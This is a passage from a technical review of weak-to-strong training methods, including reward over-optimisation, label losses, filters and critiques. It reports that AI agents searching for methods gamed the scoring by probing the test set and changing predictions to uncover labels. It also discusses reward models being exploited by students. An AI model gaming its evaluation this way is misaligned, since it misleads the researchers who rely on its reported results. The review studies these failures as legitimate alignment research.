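| 4 | 9 | 0.75 | 0.58 |

When the reward weight λ and the KL penalty weight are both zero, the student copies the teacher. Raising λ increases the benefit of a correct reward and the harm of a wrong one. A heavy KL penalty limits both effects, but it also preserves the student's errors from before training.

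The scale of the reward matters as much as λ, because doubling every score has the same effect as doubling λ. An overconfident reward model, whose scores are too far apart, therefore has more influence than the developer intended. A value of λ that works with one reward model may be far too high for another.

When the student only chooses between two fixed answers, a very large reward weight λ makes it, at worst, about as accurate as the reward model. A student that writes its own responses can do worse than that, because it can find responses that the reward model overrates. Le and colleagues' reward models were much less reliable at picking the best of four responses than at judging pairs, and a student in training effectively chooses among far more than four.

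Training moves the student gradually from its starting model towards the optimum, so stopping early resembles a heavier KL penalty. The match isn't exact, since the student may learn from the labels and the reward at different speeds.

### The over-optimisation curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the standard measurements of over-optimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its score as the true, or gold, reward. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preference labels, then optimised GPT-3 models against these smaller models and tracked both scores. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold reward rose and then fell.

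If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold reward under reinforcement learning followed

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. The peak is at $d=e^{a/b-1}$. Take $a=1$ and $b=0.5$, which are invented values. The gold reward then peaks at 1.36 when the KL divergence is 7.4, falls to 0.98 at a divergence of 25 and returns to zero at about 55. With $b=0.4$, the peak moves to a divergence of about 20. A modest change in the quality of the reward model can therefore shift the best stopping point a long way, and a developer without gold rewards can't measure $b$.

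A different method, best-of-$n$ sampling, generates $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Its curve is $d(a-bd)$. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from experiments with up to 1,000 responses, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

In their experiments, a KL penalty affected the gold reward the same way as stopping early. It made the gold reward level off sooner but didn't raise it at a given distance from the starting model, although they warn that this may depend on other training settings. They also compared students with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger student gained less from the same reward model, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same distance. This is mildly reassuring for weak supervision, since the larger student didn't exploit the reward any sooner. However, they tested only two sizes and expected that more capable models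 might manipulate a reward in ways these models could not.

Gao and colleagues distinguish two main causes of the gap between the scores. The first is ordinary error. If the learned reward equals the true reward plus independent, normally distributed error with the same variance, then on average only half of any increase in the learned reward is real, but the true reward still rises. The second is text unlike the reward model's training data. If longer answers were usually better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold reward mainly to the second cause.

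DPO has no separate reward model, but it over-optimises in a similar way. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning to DPO and related methods, using GPT-4 win rates in place of the gold reward. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve. Correcting the training objective for length didn't prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

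### Newer models and the amount of preference data

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how far a student should move from its starting model for a given number of comparisons. In their theoretical model, true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and each prompt makes a fraction $p$ of all responses relevant. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the gain in true reward is at most

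$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The limit on data arises because $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to a given prompt. In this model, the comparisons provide no information about other responses. The best of $n$ normally distributed rewards is at most about $\sqrt{2\log n}$ standard deviations above average, so the possible gain grows very slowly with more data.

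For example, with $p=0.01$ and 10,000 comparisons, the limit on the gain stops rising at a KL divergence of 5.3, where it is 3.3 standard deviations. With a million comparisons, it stops rising at a KL divergence of 9.9, where it is 4.5 standard deviations, so 100 times as much data justifies moving less than twice as far from the starting model.

Aouad and colleagues tested the effect of data with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and Qwen3 reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold reward grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, which explained between 95% and 99% of the variation. A plain $\log M$ fitted nearly as well, and slightly better for the smallest model with noisy labels. These results support the view that data sets the limit in current models, but the fits describe only the height of the peak, not how fast the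 gold reward falls after it. The experiments also selected or reweighted responses that a fixed model had already written, so no student could learn new ways to exploit the reward.

The trend persisted in the noisy experiments, where about a third of the labels contradicted the gold model's ranking. But those errors were random, so they average out with more comparisons. A weak teacher that prefers longer answers makes the same mistake repeatedly, so a reward model trained on more of its labels will learn that preference more precisely. Extra weakly labelled data therefore probably protects against over-optimisation less than these experiments suggest.

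Afzali and colleagues' online DPO experiment is closer to the weak-label case because their student wrote new responses and a weak annotator judged them. On TL;DR, the student ended up worse than it started, but a single final score can't show whether it improved first.

### Fitting the weak labels too closely

The student can also overtrain on the label loss itself. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that

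$$\big|\text{err}(\text{student})-\text{err}(\text{teacher})\big|\le C\sqrt{D},$$

where errors are KL divergences from the truth, $D$ is the KL divergence between teacher and student, and $C$ is a constant. Training on weak labels reduces $D$, so it also reduces the most that the student can gain.

The same point holds for accuracy on yes-or-no questions. If the teacher is right 70% of the time and the student disagrees with it on 10% of questions, the student's accuracy is between 60% and 80%. If they disagree on 20%, the range is 50% to 90%. More disagreement makes a larger gain possible but doesn't show that the student has improved on the teacher.

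Yao and colleagues tested longer training on a dataset of harmless and harmful responses. The weak teacher, GPT-2-Base, had an accuracy of 90.95%. As training continued, larger GPT-2 students became less accurate, and the largest, GPT-2-XL, fell below the teacher. Their calibration improved, meaning that their confidence came to match their accuracy more closely, as the teacher's did. A developer who tracked only calibration would have thought the students were getting better.

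Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, explain how a student can correct its teacher's mistakes and later learn them. In their model, inputs contain an easy clue to the right label, a hard clue or both. The weak teacher can use only the easy clue, so it guesses on inputs with only the hard one. But it correctly labels inputs that contain both, and the student learns the hard clue from them.

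Oh and colleagues prove that, with plenty of data, a student stopped early enough predicts the true label for every training example, including those the teacher got wrong. They don't prove what happens later, but they explain why the correction may not last. The logistic loss produces small updates from examples the student already fits and large ones from examples whose labels it contradicts. If the student's score favours the given label by 3 on a correctly labelled example and opposes it by 3 on a mislabelled one, the mislabelled example produces an update about 20 times as large. A small number of wrong labels can then outweigh the correct ones, and the student begins to lose the hard clue.

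Their simulations showed this pattern with a teacher that was 85.1% accurate. With 75 examples, the student memorised the labels and did about as well as the teacher. With 2,000, it did better than the teacher even after fitting every label. With 20,000, it became almost perfectly accurate early in training and then got worse. On altered images of handwritten digits, the student finished 1.4 points behind the teacher with 500 examples, 2.4 points ahead with 1,000 and 0.7 points ahead with 2,500. The standard deviation between runs was often more than 2 points, so the digit experiment is only weak evidence that the student's lead rises and then falls as examples are added.

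Both studies used classifiers without a reward term. But a reward model trained on weak preferences is the same kind of classifier, so it can also learn the teacher's mistakes if it trains for too long. A developer may therefore need one stopping point for the reward model and another for the student that trains on its scores.

### Confident errors where the teacher cannot judge

A strong student may know about cases that its weak teacher does not, and *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024) gives amphetamine as an example. Ideally, weak-to-strong generalisation would extend the good behaviour learned from the teacher's labels to such cases. The paper warns that the student might instead behave well only in cases the teacher can judge, and the weak labels wouldn't reveal the difference.

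Osooli, Batool and colleagues measure a version of this problem in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026). They train a weak Llama model on human preferences, either by fine-tuning it on the preferred responses or by training a reward model and using reinforcement learning. The weak model then labels new pairs, and a stronger Llama model learns from these labels by one of the same two methods, giving four combinations.

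To measure a model's confidence on a pair, the team takes the average log-probability per token of each response and applies the sigmoid to the difference. A score above 0.5 means the model favours the response people preferred. A blind-spot error is a pair on which the strong model is confidently wrong (a score below 0.25) while the weak model is unsure (a score between 0.25 and 0.75). The table gives these errors as a share of all the strong model's errors, along with the variance of its confidence scores.

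| Dataset | Weak model's training | Strong model's training | Variance | Blind-spot share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning | 0.014 | 0.2% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fine-tuning | Reward | 0.016 | 1.9% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Reward | Fine-tuning | 0.014 | 0.6% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Reward | Reward | 0.088 | 45.7% |
| HH-RLHF | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning | 0.025 | 2.3% |
| HH-RLHF | Fine-tuning | Reward | 0.041 | 16.2% |
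| HH-RLHF | Reward | Fine-tuning | 0.025 | 4.0% |
| HH-RLHF | Reward | Reward | 0.050 | 7.3% |

In all four direct comparisons, training the strong model on a reward gave a higher blind-spot share than fine-tuning it on the same weak model's choices. This is a reason for caution about reward terms, although the share doesn't show whether the strong model made more errors overall. The paper calls the blind-spot errors "deception", but the measure counts only confident mistakes and is not evidence of intent.

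The variance of the strong model's confidence predicted the blind-spot share better than the other quantities that Osooli and colleagues compared. The rank correlation between the two was 0.93, where 1 would mean that both put the eight cases in the same order, and it was still 0.89 without the most extreme case. Part of this relationship follows from the definitions. A model whose scores all lie close to 0.5 can't make a confident error, so a wider spread of scores makes blind-spot errors possible.

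Variance doesn't fully explain the blind-spot share. On HH-RLHF, the strong model trained on a reward had lower variance when its teacher was fine-tuned, but more than twice the blind-spot share. Where the teacher is uncertain therefore matters too. The team describes the correlations as exploratory because they come from only eight cases in one model family.

### Length bias in the weak model's change

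A reward based on how training changed a weak model reflects all of those changes, including some that have little to do with correctness. Length is a common example. The 2024 study of DPO found that smaller models rely more on simple features such as length, which is a concern when the reward comes from a small model.

Park and colleagues found such a bias on Color Cube and Binary Matrix, where the weak model's change favoured short answers so strongly that the students did worse than with the verifier alone. Measuring the change from a later copy of the weak model raised the scores considerably. This excludes whatever the weak model had learned before that copy, which presumably included much of the shift towards short answers.

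The verifier revealed this problem by showing that the scores were too low. A student trained only on the weak model's log-ratio could have the same bias, and its reward would keep rising as its answers became shorter.

### Choosing the settings without correct labels

Researchers usually choose λ and the stopping point by comparing students on data with gold labels, although weak supervision is meant for problems where such labels don't exist. Aouad et al., for instance, used the gold reward on their test prompts to find the best number of responses to sample. Le et al. and Feng et al. tuned some settings on datasets that also appear in their results.

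Choosing settings on the test data can exaggerate a gain. If ten settings all have a true accuracy of 75% and each is tested on a separate sample of 500 pairs, each score has a standard error of about 1.9 points. The highest of the ten will then be 3 points too high on average. Testing them all on the same pairs reduces the exaggeration because the scores then share some of their error. Even so, many gains from added terms are smaller than 3 points, including the 0.9-point average improvement of Le and colleagues' method on unfamiliar datasets.

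One substitute is to choose the student that agrees best with held-out weak labels, but by the bound of Yao and colleagues, that student has the least room to improve on the teacher. This test can detect that a student has failed to learn the task, but not when it starts learning the teacher's mistakes.

In experiments by Burns and colleagues, not knowing when to stop training reduced the performance gap recovered (PGR) by roughly 5 to 15 percentage points, depending on the task.

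Some methods avoid part of the search for good settings. Afzali and colleagues weight each pair by the annotator's confidence, so they don't need to find the best cutoff for discarding uncertain pairs. Jeon and colleagues use the student's predictions to set the weights on their weak teachers. Both rules work without gold labels for the student's training data, but they fail when the annotator or the student, respectively, is confidently wrong. Neither rule determines when to stop training.

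A setting is also easier to choose if its exact value hardly matters. When Park and colleagues varied the strength of their amplification, every positive value they tried gave a higher final score than no amplification. Values above 0.5 made little further difference, so they could use 0.5 as a default. The same may not be true of an ordinary reward term, because Park and colleagues still used a verifier to determine which answers their student should favour. Le and colleagues' results, for example, depended on the weight of their added term.

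Two results from 2026 suggest other ways to choose without gold labels on the final task, though neither paper tests them for this purpose. A developer could find the best KL divergence in a small experiment with gold labels, then increase it with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, as the theory of Aouad and colleagues implies. This assumes that the weak labels' errors are as harmless as random noise. A developer could also stop training when the strong model's confidence scores begin to spread out. Swapping the two responses in a pair turns a score of 0.8 into 0.2, so the developer can measure the distance from 0.5 without knowing which response is better. Osooli and colleagues propose testing variance as a signal for early stopping, but scores can also spread out because the strong model is becoming correctly confident.

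Validating on a small set of human labels would make any of these choices safer. Most of the experiments already have such labels, because they use them to train the weak teacher, but keeping some for validation leaves fewer for the teacher. The labels also cover only cases that people can judge, so a setting that works well on them may still allow confident errors on the harder cases the developer wanted the strong model to handle.

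## Remedies that use no reward term, and how they compare

A reward term requires another model or another training stage, and its weight is hard to choose without correct labels. It is worth adding only if it works better than simpler changes, such as a different label loss or a better choice of training examples. Some of these changes have closed most of the gap between teacher and ceiling, though mainly on questions with a short, fixed list of possible answers.

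### The confidence loss

Burns and colleagues tried to keep the student from copying its teacher's mistakes by training it partly on its own predictions. For a yes-or-no question, let $q$ be the teacher's probability of yes and $p$ the student's, and let $\mathrm{CE}(a,p)$ be the usual cross-entropy loss for training $p$ towards a target $a$. The confidence loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{conf}}=(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(q,p)+\alpha\,\mathrm{CE}(\hat p,p),$$

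where $\hat p$ is the student's current prediction rounded to 0 or 1. This is the same as ordinary training towards the single target $(1-\alpha)q+\alpha\hat p$.

Suppose the right answer is yes, the teacher gives it a probability of 0.4, and the student gives it 0.7. Naive training pulls the student down towards 0.4. With $\alpha=0.75$ the target is 0.85, so the student becomes more confident in the right answer. But the loss reinforces the student's mistakes in the same way. If the student gives yes only 0.3 and the teacher gives it 0.9, the target is about 0.23, and the student moves further from the right answer. The method therefore helps only if the student is usually right where the two models disagree.

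Burns and colleagues used $\alpha=0.75$ for the largest students and 0.5 for the rest. They raised $\alpha$ from zero over the first fifth of training, so the student starts by learning the task from the teacher. They also chose the rounding threshold so that exactly half of the predictions in each batch became yes. This gives the student a little information that the weak labels may not contain, namely that both answers are equally common in the datasets.

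The confidence loss raised the median PGR on the 22 language benchmarks from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest teacher and the largest student. The team tuned the method on smaller models and only eight of the datasets, so tuning on the test tasks can't explain most of the gain. For smaller students, the loss did slightly worse than naive training, and it sometimes hurt performance when teacher and student were close in size.

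The loss was the team's best method only on the language benchmarks. Bootstrapping was best on chess, and the extra generative fine-tuning was best on the ChatGPT preference data. The balancing step is practical only when there are few possible answers, so the loss doesn't apply directly to chess moves or free text. It does apply to pairs of responses, but in Le and colleagues' preference experiments it did worse on average than naive training on the training dataset.

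Burns and colleagues also tried targets proportional to the product of the teacher's and the student's probabilities. These worked better than naive training on two language tasks but less well than the main confidence loss. Using the geometric mean instead gave no improvement. This is discouraging for simple compromises between the two models, because a student that stays equally close to its teacher and to its own starting point also ends up at the geometric mean. Ordinary regularisation, including dropout, stronger weight decay and training fewer parameters, gave no significant gain either.

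The 80% depends heavily on the teacher's errors being hard to copy. In a further experiment, the team added a sentence to every prompt giving the teacher's answer, which made it trivial to copy. Average PGR fell to 0.2% for naive training and 4.6% for the confidence loss.

### Bootstrapping through intermediate models

Bootstrapping replaces one large step from teacher to student with several small ones. The weak teacher labels data for a slightly larger model, which labels data for the next, and so on up to the student. Burns and colleagues tried this on chess, where naive PGR was high for small gaps between models and low for large ones. They put two models between teacher and student and used 50,000 new puzzles at each step.

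As the student grew, accuracy levelled off with naive training but kept rising with bootstrapping, which helped the largest students most. In preliminary tests, bootstrapping gave only small gains on the language benchmarks and none on the preference data. On those tasks, naive PGR didn't fall as the gap between the models widened, so smaller steps could not help much.

In *Trust Functions*, a chain of Qwen3 models gave smaller gains on chess. A 4-billion-parameter student scored 30.1% when trained as part of the chain and 27.0% when trained directly on a 0.6-billion-parameter model's labels. For a 14-billion-parameter student, the scores were 39.1% and 38.1%. Bootstrapping also requires training every model in the chain, so it may not take less compute than adding a reward term.

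### Reversing the cross-entropy

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, keep the weak labels but exchange the roles of teacher and student in the loss. On a yes-or-no question, the reverse cross-entropy is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rev}}=-p\log q-(1-p)\log(1-q).$$

The ordinary loss averages the student's negative log-probabilities over the teacher's predictions. The reverse loss swaps the two models' roles, so it is lowest when the student puts all its probability on the answer to which the teacher gives the higher probability.

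The benefit comes from how strongly each label pulls on the student. Let $z$ be the student's log-odds of yes. The two gradients are

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\text{weak}}}{\partial z}=p-q,\qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\text{rev}}}{\partial z}=-p(1-p)\log\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

Suppose the correct answer is yes, and the student gives it a probability of 0.95 while the teacher gives it 0.1. The ordinary gradient is 0.85 and the reverse gradient is 0.10, so the wrong label has about an eighth as much effect on the student. The reverse gradient is also small when the teacher is unsure, and it is zero at $q=0.5$. But it is just as small when the student is confidently wrong and the teacher is right, so a correct label does little to fix the student's error.

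Minimising reverse cross-entropy is equivalent to maximising, with no KL penalty, the average reward $\log w(y)$ over the student's answers, where $w$ is the teacher's distribution. This reward is computed entirely from the weak labels, so any gain must come from what the student already knows or from its limited ability to fit the labels.

Yao and colleagues prove a guarantee for the closely related reverse KL divergence. If the student can represent the truth and its available functions form a convex set, then

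$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{truth}\,\|\,\text{student})\le\mathrm{KL}(\text{truth}\,\|\,\text{teacher})-\mathrm{KL}(\text{student}\,\|\,\text{teacher}).$$

This has the same form as the misfit theorem of Charikar and colleagues and the same main weakness. In classification, even training only a final linear layer doesn't quite meet the convexity condition. A softmax turns the layer's outputs into probabilities, and averaging the probabilities from two such layers usually gives a function that no single such layer can produce.

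In the experiments, the reverse losses produced better students than the ordinary losses in most settings, and reverse cross-entropy also had an advantage when combined with a confidence term.

### Using the student's answers where it knows them

The confidence loss gives the student's own predictions the same weight on every question. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* adds a classifier that predicts whether the student can answer a question correctly. The classifier was trained on questions from ARC, a set of school science questions, each labeled by whether a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model answered it correctly. It learned to give high scores to questions the model got right. It gave 99.6% to a question about the disease that results from unregulated cell division and 12.7% to one about the small sacs at the end of the bronchioles.

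On a new task, the student trains on its own answer if the classifier's score is above 80%. Otherwise it trains on the weak label, slightly adjusted towards the labels of similar questions. The table gives PGR in percent on three question-answering datasets, for one 14-billion-parameter student and two teachers.

| Method | SciQ, GPT-2 teacher | BoolQ, GPT-2 teacher | CosmosQA, GPT-2 teacher | SciQ, Qwen-1.8B teacher | BoolQ, Qwen-1.8B teacher | CosmosQA, Qwen-1.8B teacher |
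|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 46.0 | 3.9 | 21.4 | 44.8 | 17.6 | 21.2 |
| Confidence loss | 61.0 | −10.8 | 27.5 | 59.4 | 32.9 | 20.9 |
| Reverse KL | 48.1 | 5.5 | 30.7 | 50.0 | 33.7 | 31.4 |
| Selective | 64.8 | 14.9 | 35.2 | 70.8 | 40.7 | 44.6 |

The selective method did best in all six columns but stayed well short of the ceiling. Reverse KL beat naive training every time, by 0.4 to 2.1 accuracy points. The confidence loss helped most on SciQ but left the student below its GPT-2 teacher on BoolQ, so the 80% that Burns and colleagues found is not typical of open models.

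Part of the selective method's advantage comes from the correct ARC labels rather than from selection. With the Qwen teacher, a student that trained on the same ARC data but didn't use the classifier to choose labels reached 64.4% on SciQ and 33.1% on BoolQ, achieving at least two thirds of the full method's gain over naive training on both. On CosmosQA it achieved only about a third of the gain.

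The classifier also has to work on tasks for which nobody has correct labels. One measure is how often it scores a question the student can answer above one it can't, where guessing would give 50%. After training on ARC, it did this 89% of the time on SciQ and about 80% on BoolQ and CosmosQA, but only 48% on the mathematics problems in GSM8K. On GSM8K, its choice between the student's answer and the weak label would have been no better than random.

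### Trust functions

Another option is to filter out doubtful weak labels. The simplest filter keeps only the labels the teacher is most confident in. Burns and colleagues kept the top 5% to 20%. This helped when about 60% of the weak labels were correct, but stopped helping once 70% to 80% were.

*Trust Functions* instead filters labels using the teacher's internal activations. A small neural network reads the activations at the last token of the teacher's answer and estimates the probability that the answer is correct. The network trains on questions with known answers, then scores labels in other datasets of the same kind. For general knowledge, it trained on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, and scored labels for five other multiple-choice datasets. The student then trained on the labels with the highest scores.

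The next table gives average accuracy on the five datasets. OLMo2-1B taught the OLMo2 student, and Qwen3-0.6B taught the Qwen3 students. All trained students in a column had the same number of training examples.

| Training examples | OLMo2-13B | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8 | 69.1 | 77.3 | 79.4 |
| Random weak labels | 74.7 | 74.0 | 83.8 | 86.0 |
| Chosen by public reward models | 78.4 | 71.7 | 82.6 | 86.1 |
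| Chosen by teacher's confidence, with five examples in its prompt | 77.9 | 74.4 | 84.8 | 86.5 |
| Chosen by trust function | 80.9 | 75.0 | 84.9 | 87.1 |
| Correct labels | 81.2 | 74.8 | 85.2 | 87.0 |

The researchers call results like these near-lossless, meaning that a statistical test couldn't distinguish the student from one trained on correct labels. Five of the eight students they tested on general knowledge met this standard, and a sixth did significantly better than with correct labels. But naive training also came within about 1.5 points of correct labels for three of the four students in the table, and its PGR for Qwen3-14B was 97%. Using the teacher's confidence came within 0.6 points of the trust function for every Qwen3 student, and it needed five solved examples instead of a trained filter. The filter helped OLMo2-13B much more, adding 6.2 points to naive training.

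The paper reports "recovery", which is measured from the student's score before training, rather than PGR, which is measured from the teacher's score. The two can differ a lot. On chess, OLMo2-13B scored zero before training, 41.5% with the trust function and 54.5% with correct labels, so its recovery was 76%. Its teacher scored 28.5%, so its PGR was 50%.

The Qwen3 students did much better on chess. With the trust function, the 14-billion-parameter student scored 44.1%, compared with 39.9% when it was trained on the same number of randomly chosen puzzles with correct labels. Nearly all of this advantage came from the choice of puzzles, since the student scored 43.6% when the teacher's moves on the chosen puzzles were replaced with correct ones. A developer with correct labels could choose puzzles the same way, so that student would be the fairer ceiling. The chosen puzzles were easier, which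 explains part of the advantage for small students, but random puzzles of matching difficulty didn't help the larger ones.

Filtering also improved bootstrapping. When labels were filtered at every step in a chain of Qwen3 models, the 14-billion-parameter student reached 48.2% on chess.

In mathematics, the researchers trained the filter on MATH and used it to choose solutions to harder problems. The teacher, Qwen3-1.7B, solved 4.3% of AIME problems. A Qwen3-4B student rose from 10.9% to 19.6% with randomly chosen weak solutions, 22.0% with filtered ones and 22.9% with correct answers. These students trained with GRPO, so this method does use rewards, although the component it adds is still a filter. The gains from filtering were smaller for the Qwen3-8B students, at 0.6 or 0.7 points.

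A trust function, like the selective method's classifier, needs correct labels from a related task. It became less reliable when the form of the task changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. A filter that uses correct labels has information that the weak labels lack, and so would a reward model trained on the same data.

### Weak critiques

A weak model that can't solve a problem may still detect that a solution has skipped a condition. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) use the weak model to criticise the strong model's answers, and the strong model then revises them.

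The first test involved no training. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, a 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 model scored 61.6% alone and 72.1% after revising its answers in response to a 3.8-billion-parameter critic. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the score rose only from 50.5% to 52.0%. On 60 AIME problems, a 1.7-billion-parameter critic raised Qwen3-8B's score from 71.7% to 75.0%, a gain of two problems.

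Much of the IFEval gain may come from having a second try. Jin and colleagues gave the strong model 16 attempts at each task and counted the tasks it solved at least once. It solved 77.8% without revision, 90.8% when it revised using ordinary critiques, and 88.0% when it revised using critiques that had previously turned right answers into wrong ones. The right comparison for measuring what the weak model contributes would be a strong model that revises its answers without any critique.

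On-policy critique distillation trains the student to answer as if it had read the weak model's critique. The student answers a question, the weak model criticises the answer, and the student revises it. The method keeps the critique only if it is relevant and the revised answer is correct. A frozen copy of the student then reads the critique and assigns probabilities to each token of the original answer, and the student learns to match those probabilities without seeing the critique. The next round uses fresh answers and critiques because the improved student makes different mistakes. Jin and colleagues report that the student kept improving over successive rounds on reasoning and alignment benchmarks.

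This method has no separate reward term, but its filter requires information about whether the revised answer is correct, which is what a verifier would supply in reinforcement learning. A fair comparison is therefore with verifier-based methods such as OPRD, not with methods that use only weak labels.

### Methods found by AI agents

In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 searched for better weak-to-strong methods. Each started from a different vague suggestion, ran its own experiments and shared the results. The weak teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the strong student was Qwen3-4B-Base. The main task was to predict which of two chat responses people prefer, and the test pairs came from both the training datasets and unfamiliar ones.

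Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four published approaches and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after a combined 800 hours of work over five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a technical report by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, gives pseudocode for five of the agents' methods, but not for the one that reached 0.97.

| Method | What it does | PGR |
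|---|---|---|
| Consistency probe with evolution strategy | Favours weak labels that agree with a pattern in the student's activations, then searches for weights that make the student confident and consistent | 0.93 |
| EM posterior | Corrects each weak label using the strong model's own judgement | 0.78 |
| Overlap density | Keeps the half of the labels that best fit the student's internal representation of the responses | 0.75 |
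| MDL curriculum | Trains on the teacher's confident labels first and then on all of them | 0.68 |
| Epiplexity | Softens labels that the student finds hard to learn | 0.62 |

None of the five uses a reward model or a preference loss such as DPO. Each student could serve as a reward model, but only because the task is to predict preferences.

The best of the five does maximise a score, which makes it the nearest to a reward method. The student sees each pair in both orders. If $p$ is its probability that response A is better when A comes first, and $p'$ its probability that B is better when B comes first, the score for the pair is

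$$\big(1-|p-(1-p')|\big)\cdot|2p-1|.$$

A student that gives A 0.9 when A comes first and B 0.1 when B comes first scores 0.8. One that gives 0.9 to whichever response comes first scores only 0.16. The score doesn't depend on which response people prefer, since a student that reversed all its preferences would score the same. That information comes from the weak labels in an earlier stage of training, and training on the score then makes the student more decisive and less sensitive to order. The method also averages 16 students. Averaging usually raises accuracy whatever labels the students were trained on, so a fair ceiling would average 16 students trained on correct labels.

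The EM posterior method combines the two models' knowledge more explicitly. Suppose the strong model gives response A a 70% chance of being better, but the teacher chooses B. If the teacher is right on 80% of similar pairs, Bayes' rule lowers A's chance to 37%. If the teacher is right on only 55%, A's chance falls only to 66%. The method estimates the teacher's reliability from features such as its confidence, without using correct labels, and trains the student on the corrected probabilities.

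The 0.97 probably overestimates what the method would achieve on new chat data. Agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so they were in effect choosing methods on the test set. Some tried many random seeds and kept the best. Others changed single predictions and used the score to find out which label was correct. Anthropic disqualified the cheating it detected.

Tests on other tasks are better evidence. The researchers applied the two best methods to mathematics and coding, changing only the settings. In both tasks, the student had to judge whether a solution was correct. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, about twice the human-tuned result. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics and made the student worse on code. That method relied heavily on the judgements the strong model made before training, which were much poorer for code.

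A trial with Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training system raised the score by 0.5 points, within the noise. According to Anthropic's summary, the trial used the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as the EM posterior method, which had reached 0.78. They attribute the failure to the strong model's initial preferences between responses, which were too weak to correct the labels, and suspect that a better way of asking for them would help. The trial therefore tested only one method with one way of questioning the model, and the best method remains untested at that scale.

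### How these remedies compare with a reward term

Most of the scores above can't be compared with those of reward-term methods. A PGR of 80% on yes-or-no questions and a higher win rate on Arena-Hard measure different abilities in different models. Many preference experiments also have no true ceiling.

A few comparisons hold the task, models and ceiling fixed. In the general-knowledge experiments of *Trust Functions*, choosing labels with public reward models gave worse students than choosing them at random in six of eight cases, and the trust function was better in all eight. This is evidence that those reward models judge short factual answers poorly. But they were used to filter labels, not as a term in the loss, and the trust function had the advantage of training on similar questions.

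One of the four approaches that Anthropic's researchers tuned by hand used reinforcement learning to train the strong model to write critiques that help the teacher. It scored no more than 0.23 on chat preferences, while the agents' five methods scored 0.62 to 0.93. However, the agents had far more attempts. Wen and colleagues also say that ideas involving reinforcement learning mostly failed on models this small and might work on larger ones.

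Ye and colleagues' tree-search fine-tuning also beat their preference loss, but both methods used the environment's scores. The result therefore compares two ways of using a reward and doesn't show whether using one helps.

None of these experiments compares a reward term with the confidence loss, reverse cross-entropy or a trust function in a student that writes text. A developer could also combine a reward term with these remedies by using the confidence loss or a filter to train the reward model. Burns and colleagues leave open whether a reward model with a high PGR stays accurate when another model is trained to maximise its score.

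A direct test could use mathematics problems whose answers the researchers know but withhold from training. They would train the weak teacher, the filter and the reward model on the same small set of correct labels, so that no method had more information than another. One group of students would train on the weak solutions alone, with carefully tuned early stopping. Others would add the filter, the reward term or both. Another group would use the reward term with its scores shuffled among the responses to each problem, which removes their information but keeps their sizes. If these students improved as much as those with the real scores, the gain would have come from regularisation.

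Each method would need its own ceiling, measured as the performance of a student trained on correct solutions with the same addition. Many of the differences reported so far are only a point or two, so the researchers would choose all settings on one set of problems, test on another, and repeat every run several times.
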